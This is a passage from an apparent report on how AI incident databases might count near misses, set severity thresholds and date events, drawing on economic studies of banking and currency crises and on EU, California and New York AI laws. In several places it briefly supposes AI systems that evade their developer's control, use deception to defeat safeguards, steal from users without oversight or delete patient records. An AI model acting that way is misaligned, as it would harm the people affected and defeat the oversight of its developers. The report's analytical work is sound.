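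(The reserve figures can exceed 100% because Germany's reserves could rise while another country's fell. The weights are rounded, so the French figures don't add up exactly.)

The French franc barely moved while the lira fell by 6%, but France was under almost as much pressure as Italy. Ireland had the highest score on the list in a month when its currency rose slightly.

The researchers counted a month as a crisis if its score was at least 1.5 standard deviations above average. This gave 19 crises in the European system between 1979 and 1992, the mildest with a score of 4.0. Their main results hardly changed when they raised the threshold to two or three standard deviations or doubled the weight on reserves.

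Including the failed attacks changed the findings about causes. European countries that changed their pegs had higher inflation and faster growth in money and credit beforehand than countries in calm periods. Countries under attack did not, and their inflation and money growth were, if anything, lower. The two groups overlap only in part, since some governments devalued without being attacked. An economist who looked only at changed pegs might have concluded that loose policy provokes attacks. Similarly, a researcher who studies only successful scams learns about the victims with the weakest protection and may misjudge what fraudsters usually attempt.

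The index uses monthly data, so it may miss an attack that a central bank defeats within days. It may also miss defences that central banks conceal, such as borrowed reserves. Eichengreen and Naef later built a daily index from records of central banks' purchases and sales. They found that pressure had started building well before the Danish referendum of 1992, where accounts of the crisis usually begin.

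A bank could build a similar index for voice-cloning fraud by combining the money customers lost, the payments it froze and the hours its staff spent on suspicious calls. A month with few losses but many frozen payments would then stand out. But a central bank loses money when it defends a currency, so it has little reason to do so more than necessary. Freezing a payment costs a bank much less, and the number of frozen payments could double simply because someone made the software stricter. Staff hours would probably be the better measure because they are expensive.

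### Whether to count near misses with harm

The best reason to collect near misses is that they are so common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If one kind of AI system injures two people one year and four the next, the increase could easily be chance, but if its near misses rise from 600 to 1,200, something has almost certainly changed. Investigators can then look for the cause before many more people are hurt.

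However, the change may only be in how many people report. US pilots and other aviation workers have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975, and safety researchers regard this as a success, not as evidence that flying is dangerous. When US railways got a similar scheme, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, so its totals depend heavily on which companies take part. A better safeguard can also turn harmful events into near misses, so the near-miss count can rise as people become safer.

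The NRC's counts are less vulnerable to this because reporting is compulsory and the cut-offs are numerical. It found 138 precursors in the decade to 2018 and 74 in the decade to 2024, even though its models covered more hazards by then. Readers couldn't conclude much from a similar fall in an AI database that relies on news reports and editors' judgement.

Several industries publish their near misses separately. The NRC sends Congress a separate list of "abnormal occurrences", events it considers significant for public health or safety. The fiscal year 2025 list has nine events, none at a commercial nuclear power plant. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) describes "high potential" events in a supplement to its *Safety performance indicators* (2026).

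AI databases should collect near misses but count them separately from harmful events. Otherwise a rise in the total could mean either more harm or better safeguards.

### A record with separate fields

An event can cause minor harm and also come close to a catastrophe, so separate lists of incidents and near misses would lose information by forcing an editor to choose one label. It would be better to keep one record per event, with separate fields for the harm that occurred, the plausible worst harm and what prevented that worst harm. A fourth field could list what else would have had to fail for it to happen.

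| Invented event | Harm that occurred | Plausible worst harm | What stopped it | What else would have had to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster with a cloned voice asks a pensioner for money | None | Loss of €8,000 | A bank employee | Nothing |
| A factory robot makes a sudden movement | None | One death | The robot's own motion check | The emergency stop |
| An AI system that controls part of a power grid opens the wrong switches | 400 homes without power for 20 minutes | Two million people without power for days | An engineer at a neighbouring network | One automatic cut-out |

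All three events get a record, including the robot that the AIID would usually exclude. A researcher who prefers the AIID's rule can filter out the cases that a built-in safeguard stopped. A minister's warning that AI could disable the grid gets no record, because nothing happened.

The third event is both an incident and a near-catastrophe. A compiler could call an event a near-catastrophe if its plausible worst harm was catastrophic, its actual harm was not, and at most one more safeguard would have had to fail for the catastrophe to occur. The limit of one is arbitrary, as is the NRC's 1 in a million, but researchers who prefer a stricter limit could apply it to the same records. Where good estimates of failure rates exist, compilers could use a probability instead of the number of safeguards.

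To limit speculation in the worst-harm field, editors should start from what actually happened and suppose only that whatever stopped the harm, and the safeguards in the last column, had failed. They shouldn't add a storm, a second fault or an unusually skilled attacker. The NRC has a second analyst review every potential precursor and gives the plant's operator 30 days to comment on those it decides to count. An AI database could at least ask two editors to fill in this field separately and publish both answers when they disagree.

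Often only the company knows what stopped the harm, and it may prefer to credit its own safeguards. Without independent evidence, editors should attribute that explanation to the company or enter "unknown".

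## How severe an event must be

Lists of near-catastrophes and lists of actual harm both need a severity threshold, which for a near-catastrophe applies to the harm that could have happened. A list of actual harm could start at one emptied bank account, one death or a billion dollars of damage. Small events are usually far more common than large ones, so the threshold greatly affects how many events are counted.

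Economists must decide how severe bank failures have to be to count as a crisis, because banks fail fairly often and most failures aren't crises. Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia look for several major government measures at once, using a rule with numerical minimums that other researchers can check. They have applied the same rule since 2013.

### Laeven and Valencia's rule

Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, set two conditions for a systemic banking crisis. The banking system must show significant distress, such as runs, losses or closures, and the government must intervene significantly in response. An intervention is significant if the government takes at least three of these six measures:

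1. It freezes deposits or temporarily closes the banks.
2. It nationalises systemically important banks or takes majority stakes in them.
3. It spends at least 3% of GDP on restructuring banks, mostly by giving them new capital.
4. It or the central bank lends the banks at least 5% of their deposits and foreign liabilities, and more than twice as much as before the crisis.
5. It guarantees all the banks' liabilities, or extends guarantees beyond deposits. A higher limit on deposit insurance isn't enough.
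6. It buys assets from financial institutions worth at least 5% of GDP.

A country can also qualify through severe losses alone if bad loans exceed 20% of all loans (and their share has at least doubled within three years), if the banks that close held at least 20% of the banking system's assets, or if restructuring costs more than 5% of GDP. Latvia qualifies this way for 1995, when banks with 40% of the system's assets closed and depositors lost money, but the government did little.

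Laeven and Valencia count government measures because bank losses are hard to measure, especially in poorer countries, and because a rescue can hide or delay them. They require three measures because some governments act as a precaution. In *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, Laeven and Valencia (2013) explain that several countries offered both emergency loans and guarantees after 2007 without having a systemic crisis. They acknowledge that the exact minimum thresholds rest on judgement.

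A single threshold for bad loans would work much less well. In high-income countries, bad loans peaked at about 11% of all loans in the median crisis, so more than half of these crises never reached the 20% line. The median peak in other countries was 30%. Yet the median loss of output over four years was about 32% of a year's GDP in high-income countries and only 11% elsewhere. Countries define bad loans differently, which may explain part of the gap in peaks, but a compiler who used only this line would omit many crises in high-income countries, where output losses were typically larger.

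Under this rule, *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (Laeven and Valencia, 2018) lists 151 crises for 1970–2017. The 2026 edition lists 164 for 1970–2025. Eight of the 13 additions began between 2014 and 2016, raising the total for the original period to 159. Laeven and Valencia found the new cases by searching International Monetary Fund (IMF) reports for about 250 words and expressions that suggest banking trouble, then checking the candidates by hand.

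These totals include borderline cases that nearly meet the definition. Three of the 13 additions are borderline: Nicaragua in 2018, Vietnam in 2022 and Sri Lanka in 2023. In the 2013 edition, 13 of the 147 crises were borderline, so applying the definition strictly would have left 134.

### The bank failures of 2023

In the spring of 2023, three American banks failed within two months: Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic. Credit Suisse, the second-largest bank in Switzerland, also had to be rescued. None of these events is on Laeven and Valencia's list, even as a borderline case.

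The three American banks held $367 billion in deposits, about 2% of the national total. Emergency lending peaked at about 1% of US banks' liabilities, well below the 5% threshold. The authorities protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank but didn't extend this guarantee to other banks. Restructuring cost the government nothing.

Switzerland came closer on one measure. Credit Suisse held 14.2% of the country's banking assets, and the Swiss National Bank lent it 168 billion francs, about 20% of Swiss GDP. But Swiss banks are very large compared with the economy, so the loan was only 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities. If the floor for emergency lending had been 5% of GDP, as it is for asset purchases, the loan would have been about four times the floor.

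Even then, Switzerland wouldn't have qualified, because it would have had only one clear measure, or two if the state's guarantee to UBS, which took over Credit Suisse, had counted. Requiring three measures makes the result depend less on any single threshold or on the denominator a compiler chooses.

It was less obvious at the time that the March 2023 bank runs would not become a systemic crisis. *The March 2023 Bank Interventions in Long-Run Context* compares the rescues with eight centuries of earlier ones and finds that the vast majority of events with the same pattern of interventions had become systemic. Laeven and Valencia credit early action with stopping the runs from spreading. Their list therefore leaves out some dangerous situations that governments handled well, just as a list of devaluations leaves out successful defences of a currency.

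### What happens when the threshold moves

Laeven and Valencia's 2013 edition shows how much their list depends on the rule. For 2007–2011, it has 17 systemic crises and eight borderline cases, each of which had two of the six measures. If they had required only two, all eight, including France, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland, would have counted as systemic, for a total of 25.

Changing one of the numerical floors usually has less effect. Germany never spent 3% of GDP on restructuring its banks, but it qualified through three other measures. Spain is an exception, because it reached the 3% floor only in 2011, and with a floor of 1% its crisis would have counted as systemic from 2009. Lowering all the floors at once would add more countries.

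Laeven and Valencia also compared their list with a simple economic test, which counts any year when a country's real GDP fell and its credit growth slowed. The test matched 62 of their 147 crises, including 18 of the 24 in advanced economies, where the data are better. But it also picked out 545 other country-years. Some of these belonged to crises already on the list, but using this test alone would still produce a much longer list.

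A milder threshold makes the list longer and also changes the mix of events. Laeven and Valencia note that other researchers found more crises this way, but that the share of non-systemic crises tends to rise.

In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (2008), Robert Barro and José Ursúa use a simpler rule for economic disasters. They count any cumulative fall of at least 10%, from peak to trough, in real per-person GDP or consumption. This excludes a fall of 9.9%, which people would hardly distinguish from one of 10.1%. But each disaster has a measured size, so a researcher who prefers a cut-off of 15% or 20% can remove the smaller falls and count again. Lowering the cut-off to 5% would mean returning to the original data, and would add many more ordinary recessions.

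How much the count changes depends on how much more common small events are than large ones. Many kinds of harm are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events are vastly larger than the rest. A common way to describe them is:

*Number of events larger than x = k × x^(−a)*

Here *k* sets the overall number of events, and *a* determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Halving the threshold gives:

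*New count ÷ old count = (x/2)^(−a) ÷ x^(−a) = 2^a*

If *a* is 1, halving the threshold doubles the count. If *a* is 2, it quadruples the count. Suppose ten events have each caused more than $1 billion of damage:

| Threshold | Events if a = 1 | Events if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | 10 |
| $500 million | 20 | 40 |
| $250 million | 40 | 160 |
| $100 million | 100 | 1,000 |

Two researchers could therefore agree about every billion-dollar event and still publish totals that differ by a factor of a hundred.

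The same formula shows what share of the listed events lie close to the threshold. If *a* is 1, half of them are less than twice as large as the threshold, and if *a* is 2, three-quarters are. This matters when compilers can't measure harm accurately. If news reports capture only half of the damage from each event, the list loses that half or three-quarters of its entries, just as it would if the threshold were doubled.

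Changing the threshold affects total recorded harm less than it affects the count. When *a* is 2, the average event on the list is twice the size of the threshold, so ten events above $1 billion would add up to about $20 billion. Halving the threshold to $500 million would raise the count to 40 events but only double the total, to about $40 billion. When *a* is 1, the formula has no finite average, and the total depends mostly on the few largest events.

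Public lists of AI incidents are a poor basis for estimating *a*, because journalists are more likely to miss small events. This makes small harms look rarer than they are, so the estimate would probably be too low.

### Where AI laws draw the line

AI laws set very different thresholds for severity. A "serious incident" under the European Union's AI Act can involve a single victim, while the catastrophes defined in California and New York law involve dozens of victims or a billion dollars in damage.

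| Law and term | People | Money or property | Must the harm come from a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | "Serious harm to property" | Not specified |
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act before amendment, "critical harm" | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property | Not specified |
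| New York's RAISE Act after amendment, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes |

The EU definition also covers serious harm to the environment, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The statute doesn't explain what "serious" means. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which deals with high-risk AI systems, tries to fill that gap. (According to Mayer Brown (2026), an EU law known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the rules on high-risk systems.)

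The draft counts health conditions that require a hospital stay. For infrastructure, it requires the disruption to be irreversible, as when a power substation needs rebuilding or patient records are permanently lost. A three-day blackout affecting two million people might therefore not qualify if engineers can restore power, though it would still count if somebody died as a result.

The statute doesn't require a breach of fundamental rights to be serious, but the draft guidance would limit reports to breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The Commission's reason is that authorities might otherwise receive many reports that require no action. Guidance, which is easier to change than a statute, would then set one of the most important thresholds.

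Under the draft, damage to property must leave it unfit for its intended use, and the cost of the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. That minimum would be €1,000 for a €20,000 car and €100 million for a €2 billion power station. The Commission also wants authorities to consider other factors, such as the effect on people's livelihoods, but €2,000 of damage to the car could still qualify when €50 million of damage to the power station did not.

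AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, defines catastrophic risk by what the AI model does as well as by the amount of harm. The definition covers harm only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot's bad medical advice that seriously injured 60 people, because the model would have done none of these things.

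California sets lower thresholds for the events developers must report, which the law calls "critical safety incidents". One death or bodily injury is enough if it results from a loss of control over a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). If a model uses deception to defeat its developer's controls, that can count even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and doesn't occur in a test designed to provoke it.

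Legislators have revised their severity thresholds. An earlier version of California's bill required more than 100 victims, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York made a similar change after its bill had become law. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026, and that enforcement begins in January 2027.

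If the number of victims follows the formula above, a change from 100 victims to 50 would double or quadruple the number of events that qualify. But New York also narrowed its law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Hochul first signed it, didn't require the harm to come from a single incident. The amended text in the Senate's *S. 8828* does, and it also excludes any fall in share value.

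Suppose an AI agent working without human oversight steals $2,000 from each of 600,000 people over a year, or $1.2 billion in total. Prosecutors could have argued under the original wording that the total was enough, but under the amended wording they would first have to show that the thefts were one incident.

New York's amendments lowered the threshold for catastrophe, but they also ended the requirement to report some warning signs that cause no injury. Originally, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. Now the developer must report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, or if the event qualifies in another way.

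### Harm that falls below every threshold

Psychological harm is the most obvious gap in the American laws. The lower thresholds in California and New York refer to "bodily injury", which would usually exclude depression or a psychotic episode. The catastrophe threshold refers only to "serious injury", which neither law defines. A lawyer could argue that this includes mental illness, but the event would still need to have more than 50 victims and involve the model doing one of the three listed things.

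EU rules are broader here. The Commission's draft includes a "serious psychological disease" that prevents someone from carrying out significant activities in daily life. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), an EU code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, refers to serious harm to "mental and/or physical" health. Severe depression caused by a chatbot could therefore count under the code.

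However, much psychological harm is milder. Someone may sleep badly for a month, withdraw from friends or become dependent on a chatbot, yet keep going to work. Doctors may never diagnose an illness, and if they do, it may be impossible to tell whether the chatbot caused it. Physical injury and financial loss usually leave clearer evidence, such as an X-ray or a bank statement. A threshold that looks equally strict for mental and physical harm can therefore be much harder to meet for mental harm.

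Harm can also fall short because it is spread over several categories. Suppose a faulty update to a companion chatbot has these effects:

- 40,000 users lose sleep or feel anxious for several weeks, but none becomes seriously ill.
- The same users each spend €50 on subscriptions they didn't mean to buy, €2 million in total.
- The chatbot reveals private messages from 20 users to strangers.

The anxiety isn't a serious disease, the unwanted purchases don't damage any property, and 20 users are probably too few for a large-scale breach of rights. The event is nowhere near the American thresholds. Yet most people would probably consider it worse than a single car with €2,000 of damage, which could qualify in the EU. (Whether many small harms to different people should add up to a large one is a separate question, which matters most when compilers decide what to merge.)

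Larger events can also fall short of a threshold because their harm is split between two categories. If an AI agent evades its developer's control, seriously injures 30 people and causes $700 million of damage, it reaches neither of California's catastrophe thresholds. An event that seriously injures 51 people and causes no damage reaches one of them. If the two thresholds are equally severe, one victim is equivalent to about $20 million. At that rate, the first event's injuries and damage total $1.3 billion.

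Legislators may not have intended that exchange rate, and many people would object to putting any price on a death. Legislators could avoid setting one by adapting a rule from Laeven and Valencia, who treat three lesser measures as enough when one alone isn't. An AI law could cover any event that reaches one high threshold or two lower ones, such as 25 serious injuries and $500 million of damage. This would still miss some combinations, but it would cover the case of the AI agent.

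A footnote in the Commission's draft recommends considering the scale, scope and monetary value of harm when judging whether it is serious. An authority could use that advice to assess the event as a whole, although the draft doesn't explain how to combine anxiety with financial loss.

### One cut-off or a graded scale

A law needs a clear cut-off so that companies know whether they have to report an event. Researchers usually don't need one, and they lose information if they use it. If a database records only whether an event was catastrophic under California's definition, an event with 49 victims is recorded the same way as one with none.

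Graded scales keep more information about severity than a single threshold does. Christina and David Romer, for example, grade financial distress instead of dividing it into crisis and no crisis. The OECD's terms for AI form a rough scale, from incidents to serious incidents, the worst of which are "AI disasters." The MIT AI Risk Initiative's classification of incidents includes a five-level harm scale.

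But a five-level scale has four boundaries, and each can cause the same problem as a single cut-off. If each level covers ten times as many victims as the one below, 11 and 99 victims get the same grade, while 9 and 11 get different ones. The grades also have to be assigned consistently. The MIT tracker relies on a language model to do this, and the team's check was too small to show how well the model handles each boundary.

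Averages of such grades can also mislead. Suppose a database has ten incidents at level 2 and ten at level 4 in one year, so the average is 3. The next year, journalists report many more minor cases, and the database records 45 incidents at level 2 and 15 at level 4 that year. The average falls to 2.5, although the number of level 4 incidents has risen by 50%. Separate counts for each level would show that increase.

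A single severity grade also requires a way to compare different kinds of harm. For the companion chatbot, an editor would have to weigh anxiety against money and privacy. Separate grades for health, property and rights would avoid this and let readers apply their own weights.

A database would do best to record the amount of harm wherever sources give it: the number of people killed, seriously injured or otherwise harmed, the money lost, and how long the harm lasted. Researchers can then apply California's threshold, the EU's or their own to the same records, much as they can with Barro and Ursúa's disasters. Grades would still be useful for harm that nobody can express in numbers. Where sources disagree, editors should record a range, because an event with between 40 and 70 victims might or might not exceed California's threshold.

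Compilers who need a single list could also copy Laeven and Valencia's borderline category, which shows the cases that nearly qualified so that readers can check whether a result depends on them. AI databases would be more useful if they published totals both with and without such cases.

### How inflation and growth move a threshold

California's and New York's laws don't adjust their $1 billion threshold for inflation, so its real value will fall as prices rise. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy only as much as $744 million does today, and after about 23 years the real threshold will have halved. If damage follows the formula above and the risk stays the same, the number of qualifying events will rise over the first ten years by 34% with *a* at 1 and by 81% with *a* at 2.

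From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review every year which models and developers the state's law should cover, but the law doesn't require it to review the thresholds of 50 victims and $1 billion. New York's regulator has more freedom, because from 2028 its annual report must include any changes it recommends to the state's act.

Laeven and Valencia express most of their thresholds as shares of GDP or of bank liabilities, so inflation doesn't erode them. But such thresholds rise as the economy grows. If real GDP doubles, a bank rescue must cost twice as much in real terms to reach 3% of GDP. This makes sense for a systemic crisis, because a larger economy can bear a larger loss, but it would make less sense for injuries, since a death is no less serious in a richer or more populous country.

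If ten times as many people use an AI system, a single fault can injure more of them at once, and more events will exceed 50 victims even if the risk to each user stays the same. Unlike the events that inflation adds to the list, these do as much real harm as the older ones, so a compiler shouldn't raise the threshold to keep the count steady. Anyone who wants to know whether AI has become safer for each user needs to divide the harm by a measure of exposure.

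A compiler can set a monetary threshold in the prices of a particular year and use a price index to convert each loss to that year's prices. This requires the database to store the original amount, currency and year of each loss.

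## Which date an event receives

To convert a loss to the prices of a particular year, a compiler needs to know when the loss occurred. The date may not be obvious, because a single event can have at least six. Suppose a city uses AI software to flag suspicious benefit claims.

| Date | What happens in this invented case | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The supplier updates the software | March, Year 1 |
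| First harm | The city stops a family's payments because of a false flag | April, Year 1 |
| Discovery | An auditor finds the fault | October, Year 1 |
| Disclosure | A newspaper reports it | February, Year 2 |
| Official response | A court orders the city to stop using the software | June, Year 2 |
| Database entry | An editor adds the incident | January, Year 3 |

Now suppose the government made audits compulsory in September of Year 1, five months after the harm started, and an audit then uncovered the problem. A researcher who dates the incident by the newspaper report will place it after the audits began, and may conclude that they failed to prevent it. If audits uncover many old faults, dating incidents by report will make it look as if audits cause harm.

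### When banks got into trouble and when governments acted

Economists may have made a similar mistake in dating banking crises. Boyd, De Nicolò and Loukoianova (2010) argue in *Banking Crises and Crisis Dating* that the standard lists record when governments responded to trouble in the banks, not when it began. Laeven and Valencia, for example, usually date a crisis from the first year with both significant distress and significant government intervention. If the government waits two years to intervene, their start date will normally be two years late.

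Boyd and colleagues separate the two events with a simple model, in which banks take insured deposits, make risky loans and hold government bonds:

*Shock in year t: the banking system's profits in year t are below zero*

*Response in year t: the banking system's profits in year t − l were below zero*

Here *l* is the time the government takes to find out about the losses. In the model, lending, deposits and bank profits all drop when borrowers' projects fail, firms want fewer loans, or savers deposit less, so a researcher can look for these shocks in those figures without knowing what the government did.

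The researchers first compared four lists of crises, compiled by Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, Caprio and colleagues, Reinhart and Rogoff, and Laeven and Valencia. Although all four build on the same list from the 1990s and draw on information from regulators and central banks, they often give different dates. Each list has between 69 and 84 systemic crises, but all four give the same start year for only 41.

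Boyd and colleagues also compared the lists in pairs. Between 23% and 49.5% of the start years that appeared on at least one list in a pair were in dispute. For all crisis years, not just start years, the range was 24.5% to 43.4%. Average durations looked fairly similar, at 4.0 to 4.9 years, but two of the lists had no end dates, so the researchers had borrowed durations for them from the other two.

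They then tested whether shocks came before listed crises, using data for up to 91 countries from 1980 to 2002. They had no profit figures for whole banking systems, so they defined a shock as a year in which growth in real bank lending fell in the lowest 10% of the sample. In the year after such a shock, the odds that a country was in a listed crisis were 1.4 to 2.2 times as high as otherwise, depending on the list. These ratios follow from the published estimates, which control for economic growth, inflation and other conditions. A cut-off of 25% gave similar results. Sharp falls in deposits were much weaker predictors, perhaps because depositors react late or trust a government guarantee.

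This is weaker evidence of a delay than it seems, because the test covers every year of a crisis, not only the first. If lending collapses in the second year of a crisis and the crisis continues into a third, the collapse counts as predicting the third year, even though the crisis had already begun.

The researchers found a stronger link in data on about 3,000 banks in emerging and developing countries, but this result has a similar problem. They were predicting whether a bank would be in distress during a listed crisis, and a bank in distress one year is likely to be in distress the next. Compilers' definitions of crises are better evidence for a delay, as is the finding by Baron and colleagues that bank shares usually fall months before a panic.

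### What changes when economists date the shock

The choice of date affects what economists conclude about the causes of crises. Earlier studies had found that crises were more likely in countries with deposit insurance. The usual explanation was moral hazard, meaning that banks can take more risks because insured depositors don't worry about what their bank does with their money. Other research had found that crises were less likely where a few large banks dominated the market. Boyd and colleagues tested both claims against the listed crises and against their own measures of shocks.

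| | Listed crises | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance, country data | More likely on three of four lists | No significant effect |
| Deposit insurance, bank data | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Concentrated banking, country data | No clear effect | More likely on all four measures |
| Concentrated banking, bank data | More likely on all four lists | More likely on both measures |

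They explain the country results on deposit insurance by arguing that insurance makes a government more likely to step in, but doesn't make banks more likely to get into trouble. A researcher who dates crises by the government's response would mistake the first effect for the second. A later version, *Banking crises and crisis dating* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Rodionova, 2019), reaches the same conclusion and also covers other government guarantees.

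However, there may still be an effect on shocks that the data are too noisy to detect. One of the four estimates in the 2010 country data, for severe falls in deposits, was about as large as the weakly significant estimate for Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache's list.

The result on concentration is more consistent, since shocks were more likely in concentrated banking systems in both datasets. In the bank data, listed crises were also more likely in concentrated systems, so the choice of date can't be the only reason the earlier research found the opposite. The choice of countries and control variables probably also matters.

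Measures of shocks also have problems. Lending may fall because firms don't want to borrow, even if the banks are healthy. The two datasets also give conflicting results on exchange rates, with shocks more likely under flexible rates in some of the country tests but less likely in the bank data.

### Four disputed crises

Chaudron and de Haan (2014), in *Identifying and dating systemic banking crises*, tried to settle some disputed dates by looking at when banks failed and how much they lost. They began by comparing lists of crises for 99 countries from 1976 to 2004. Of the 549 country-years that either Caprio and colleagues or Laeven and Valencia classified as part of a systemic crisis, only 239 (44%) were on both lists. Reinhart and Rogoff's list had much higher agreement, 75%, with Caprio and colleagues' full list, but Reinhart and Rogoff had used that list as a source.

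The researchers then looked closely at four crises. For each month, they divided the losses of failed banks by the equity of the whole banking sector and treated 10% as the threshold for a systemic crisis.

| Crisis | Caprio and colleagues | Reinhart and Rogoff | Laeven and Valencia | Months above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, savings and loans | 1988–1991, not systemic | 1984–1991 | 1988, borderline | None |
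| Japan | 1992, no end date | 1992–1997 | 1997–2001 | Four between November 1998 and August 2000 |
| Norway | 1990–1993 | 1987–1993 | 1991–1993 | Between December 1991 and April 1992 |
| Turkey | 2000, no end date | 2000 | 2000–2001 | January and December 1999, October 2000 to July 2001, June 2002 |

In the United States, failures wiped out 20% of the equity of savings and loan associations (which mostly made home loans) in February 1989 and another 20% in March. But they held only about a quarter of the banking sector's equity, so the losses never reached 10% of the total. Chaudron and de Haan suspect that Reinhart and Rogoff chose 1984 because a large bank, Continental Illinois, failed that May. Its losses came from loans to energy companies and developing countries and had little to do with the later collapse in home lending.

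Two of the lists date the start of Japan's crisis to 1992, when hardly any banks failed. Reinhart and Rogoff date its end to 1997, but most of the failures came later. Between November 1998 and August 2000, losses destroyed 69% of the banking sector's equity. For Turkey, all three lists leave out June 2002, when Pamukbank failed with the largest loss of any commercial bank in the crisis.

Chaudron and de Haan conclude that Laeven and Valencia's list is the most accurate. However, they had no direct figures for losses in Japan and Norway, so they used the amount of official support instead. For those two countries they were comparing one measure of the government's response with another, so it isn't surprising that the dates were close. They date the start of Norway's crisis two months later than Laeven and Valencia do, because they used the date when the government paid the support rather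 than the date it announced it.

Even the date of a bank failure can come after the harm began, since regulators often decide when a bank has to close. Baron and colleagues found that most of Japan's major banks were close to insolvency for years before the panic of 1997. So 1992 may be a reasonable date for the start of the harm, which became impossible to hide in 1998. Economists studying what caused the losses need the earlier date, but those studying the cost of rescues may prefer the later one.

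### When a crisis ends

End dates can differ even when start dates match. All three lists have a crisis in Peru starting in 1983, but it lasts until 1990 on two of them and ends in 1983 on Laeven and Valencia's.

Laeven and Valencia use a recovery rule to date the end of a crisis. A crisis ends in the year before real GDP and real bank credit both start growing for at least two years in a row. If they have no credit figures for a country, they use GDP alone. They also cap every crisis at five years, counting the first year.

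Here is how the rule works for an invented crisis that starts in Year 1:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −3% | −1% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Credit growth | −2% | −6% | −4% | −1% | −1% | −2% | 1% | 3% |

GDP and credit first grow together for two years in Years 7 and 8, so the crisis ends in Year 6 and lasts six years. The cap shortens it to five. If credit figures were missing, the crisis would end in Year 2, because GDP grows from Year 3 onwards. Countries with poor statistics could therefore appear to recover faster than they did.

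Laeven and Valencia give two reasons for the cap. First, they measure total outstanding credit, which falls when banks write off bad loans, even if new lending has recovered. Second, the longer a slump continues, the more likely it is that something else has gone wrong in the meantime.

These are good reasons, but the cap means that "five years" on their list means "five years or more". Japan's crisis is listed as ending in 2001 only because it started in 1997. An average that treats these figures as exact will be too low. The median avoids this problem if fewer than half of the crises reach the cap, but in high-income countries more than half do, so we know only that the median crisis there lasted at least five years. Crises in poorer countries were usually shorter, and the cap probably hides part of the difference.

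Other compilers don't always say how they chose an end date. Chaudron and de Haan point out that Caprio and colleagues give no reason for ending the American savings and loan crisis in 1991, and say they can't tell why Reinhart and Rogoff end Japan's crisis in 1997. Norway's crisis ends in 1993 on all three lists. That was the last year the government supported its banks, although the heavy losses were over by April 1992.

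An AI incident also needs an end date if the harm continues for months. If a city switches off faulty benefits software in June, new claimants are safe from its errors, but families may wait another year for the money the city owes them. The date of the last wrong decision and the date of the last repayment are both useful, and a record should state which one it gives. If nobody knows whether the harm has stopped, writing "at least 14 months" would be better than entering the date of the latest article as the end.

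### How the AI Incident Database chooses a date

The AI Incident Database (AIID) gives each incident one main date. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the first of these that they can establish:

1. The date of the harmful event.
2. The date when harm first occurred, if it continued over time.
3. The earliest identifiable event in a connected series.
4. The date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation.
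5. The date of the first public report of harm.
6. The publication date of the source used to create the record.

The top three are attempts to date the event itself, though not always the first harm. Editors can date a deepfake, for example, to the day someone first distributed it, which may be weeks before it costs anyone money.

A lawsuit, recall or investigation is a response, so using its date has the same drawback as dating a banking crisis by a government rescue. The last two options are dates of disclosure. They can differ because editors choose the source that best establishes the facts, which may not be the earliest.

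Atherton and McGregor allow these later dates only as fallbacks. If a lawsuit filed in 2026 documents a discriminatory decision from 2023, the incident belongs in 2023. This order of preference is probably the best available for a database that has to put one date on every record.

Some kinds of harm need the fallbacks much more often than others. A car crash almost always has a known date, but a lender's software may reject people unfairly for years before anyone sues, and the lawsuit may not include the date the rejections began. If a new law makes it easier to sue, lawsuits will increase, and the database will date some of the older harm after the law. Economists who studied deposit insurance may have been misled in the same way.

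Editors are supposed to explain in a note when they use the date of a lawsuit or another response. But the note is free text, so a researcher who wants to leave out such dates has to read the notes one by one. A separate field for the type of date would make this much easier.

### Five events around the new year

The following events are invented, but the delays are of a kind that any compiler will encounter.

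| Event | First harm | First public report |
|---|---|---|
| A lender's AI model starts rejecting qualified applicants | 3 December, Year 1 | 12 May, Year 2 |
| A driverless van injures a pedestrian | 9 December, Year 1 | 10 December, Year 1 |
| Fraudsters use a deepfake video call to rob a company | 19 December, Year 1 | 22 December, Year 1 |
| An AI agent deletes a clinic's patient records | 30 December, Year 1 | 4 January, Year 2 |
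| A chatbot gives a customer's address to a stalker | 2 January, Year 2 | 3 January, Year 2 |

A researcher who dates five incidents by when the harm occurred would count four in Year 1 and one in Year 2, a sharp fall. Another who dates the same five by when they were reported would count two in Year 1 and three in Year 2, a rise.

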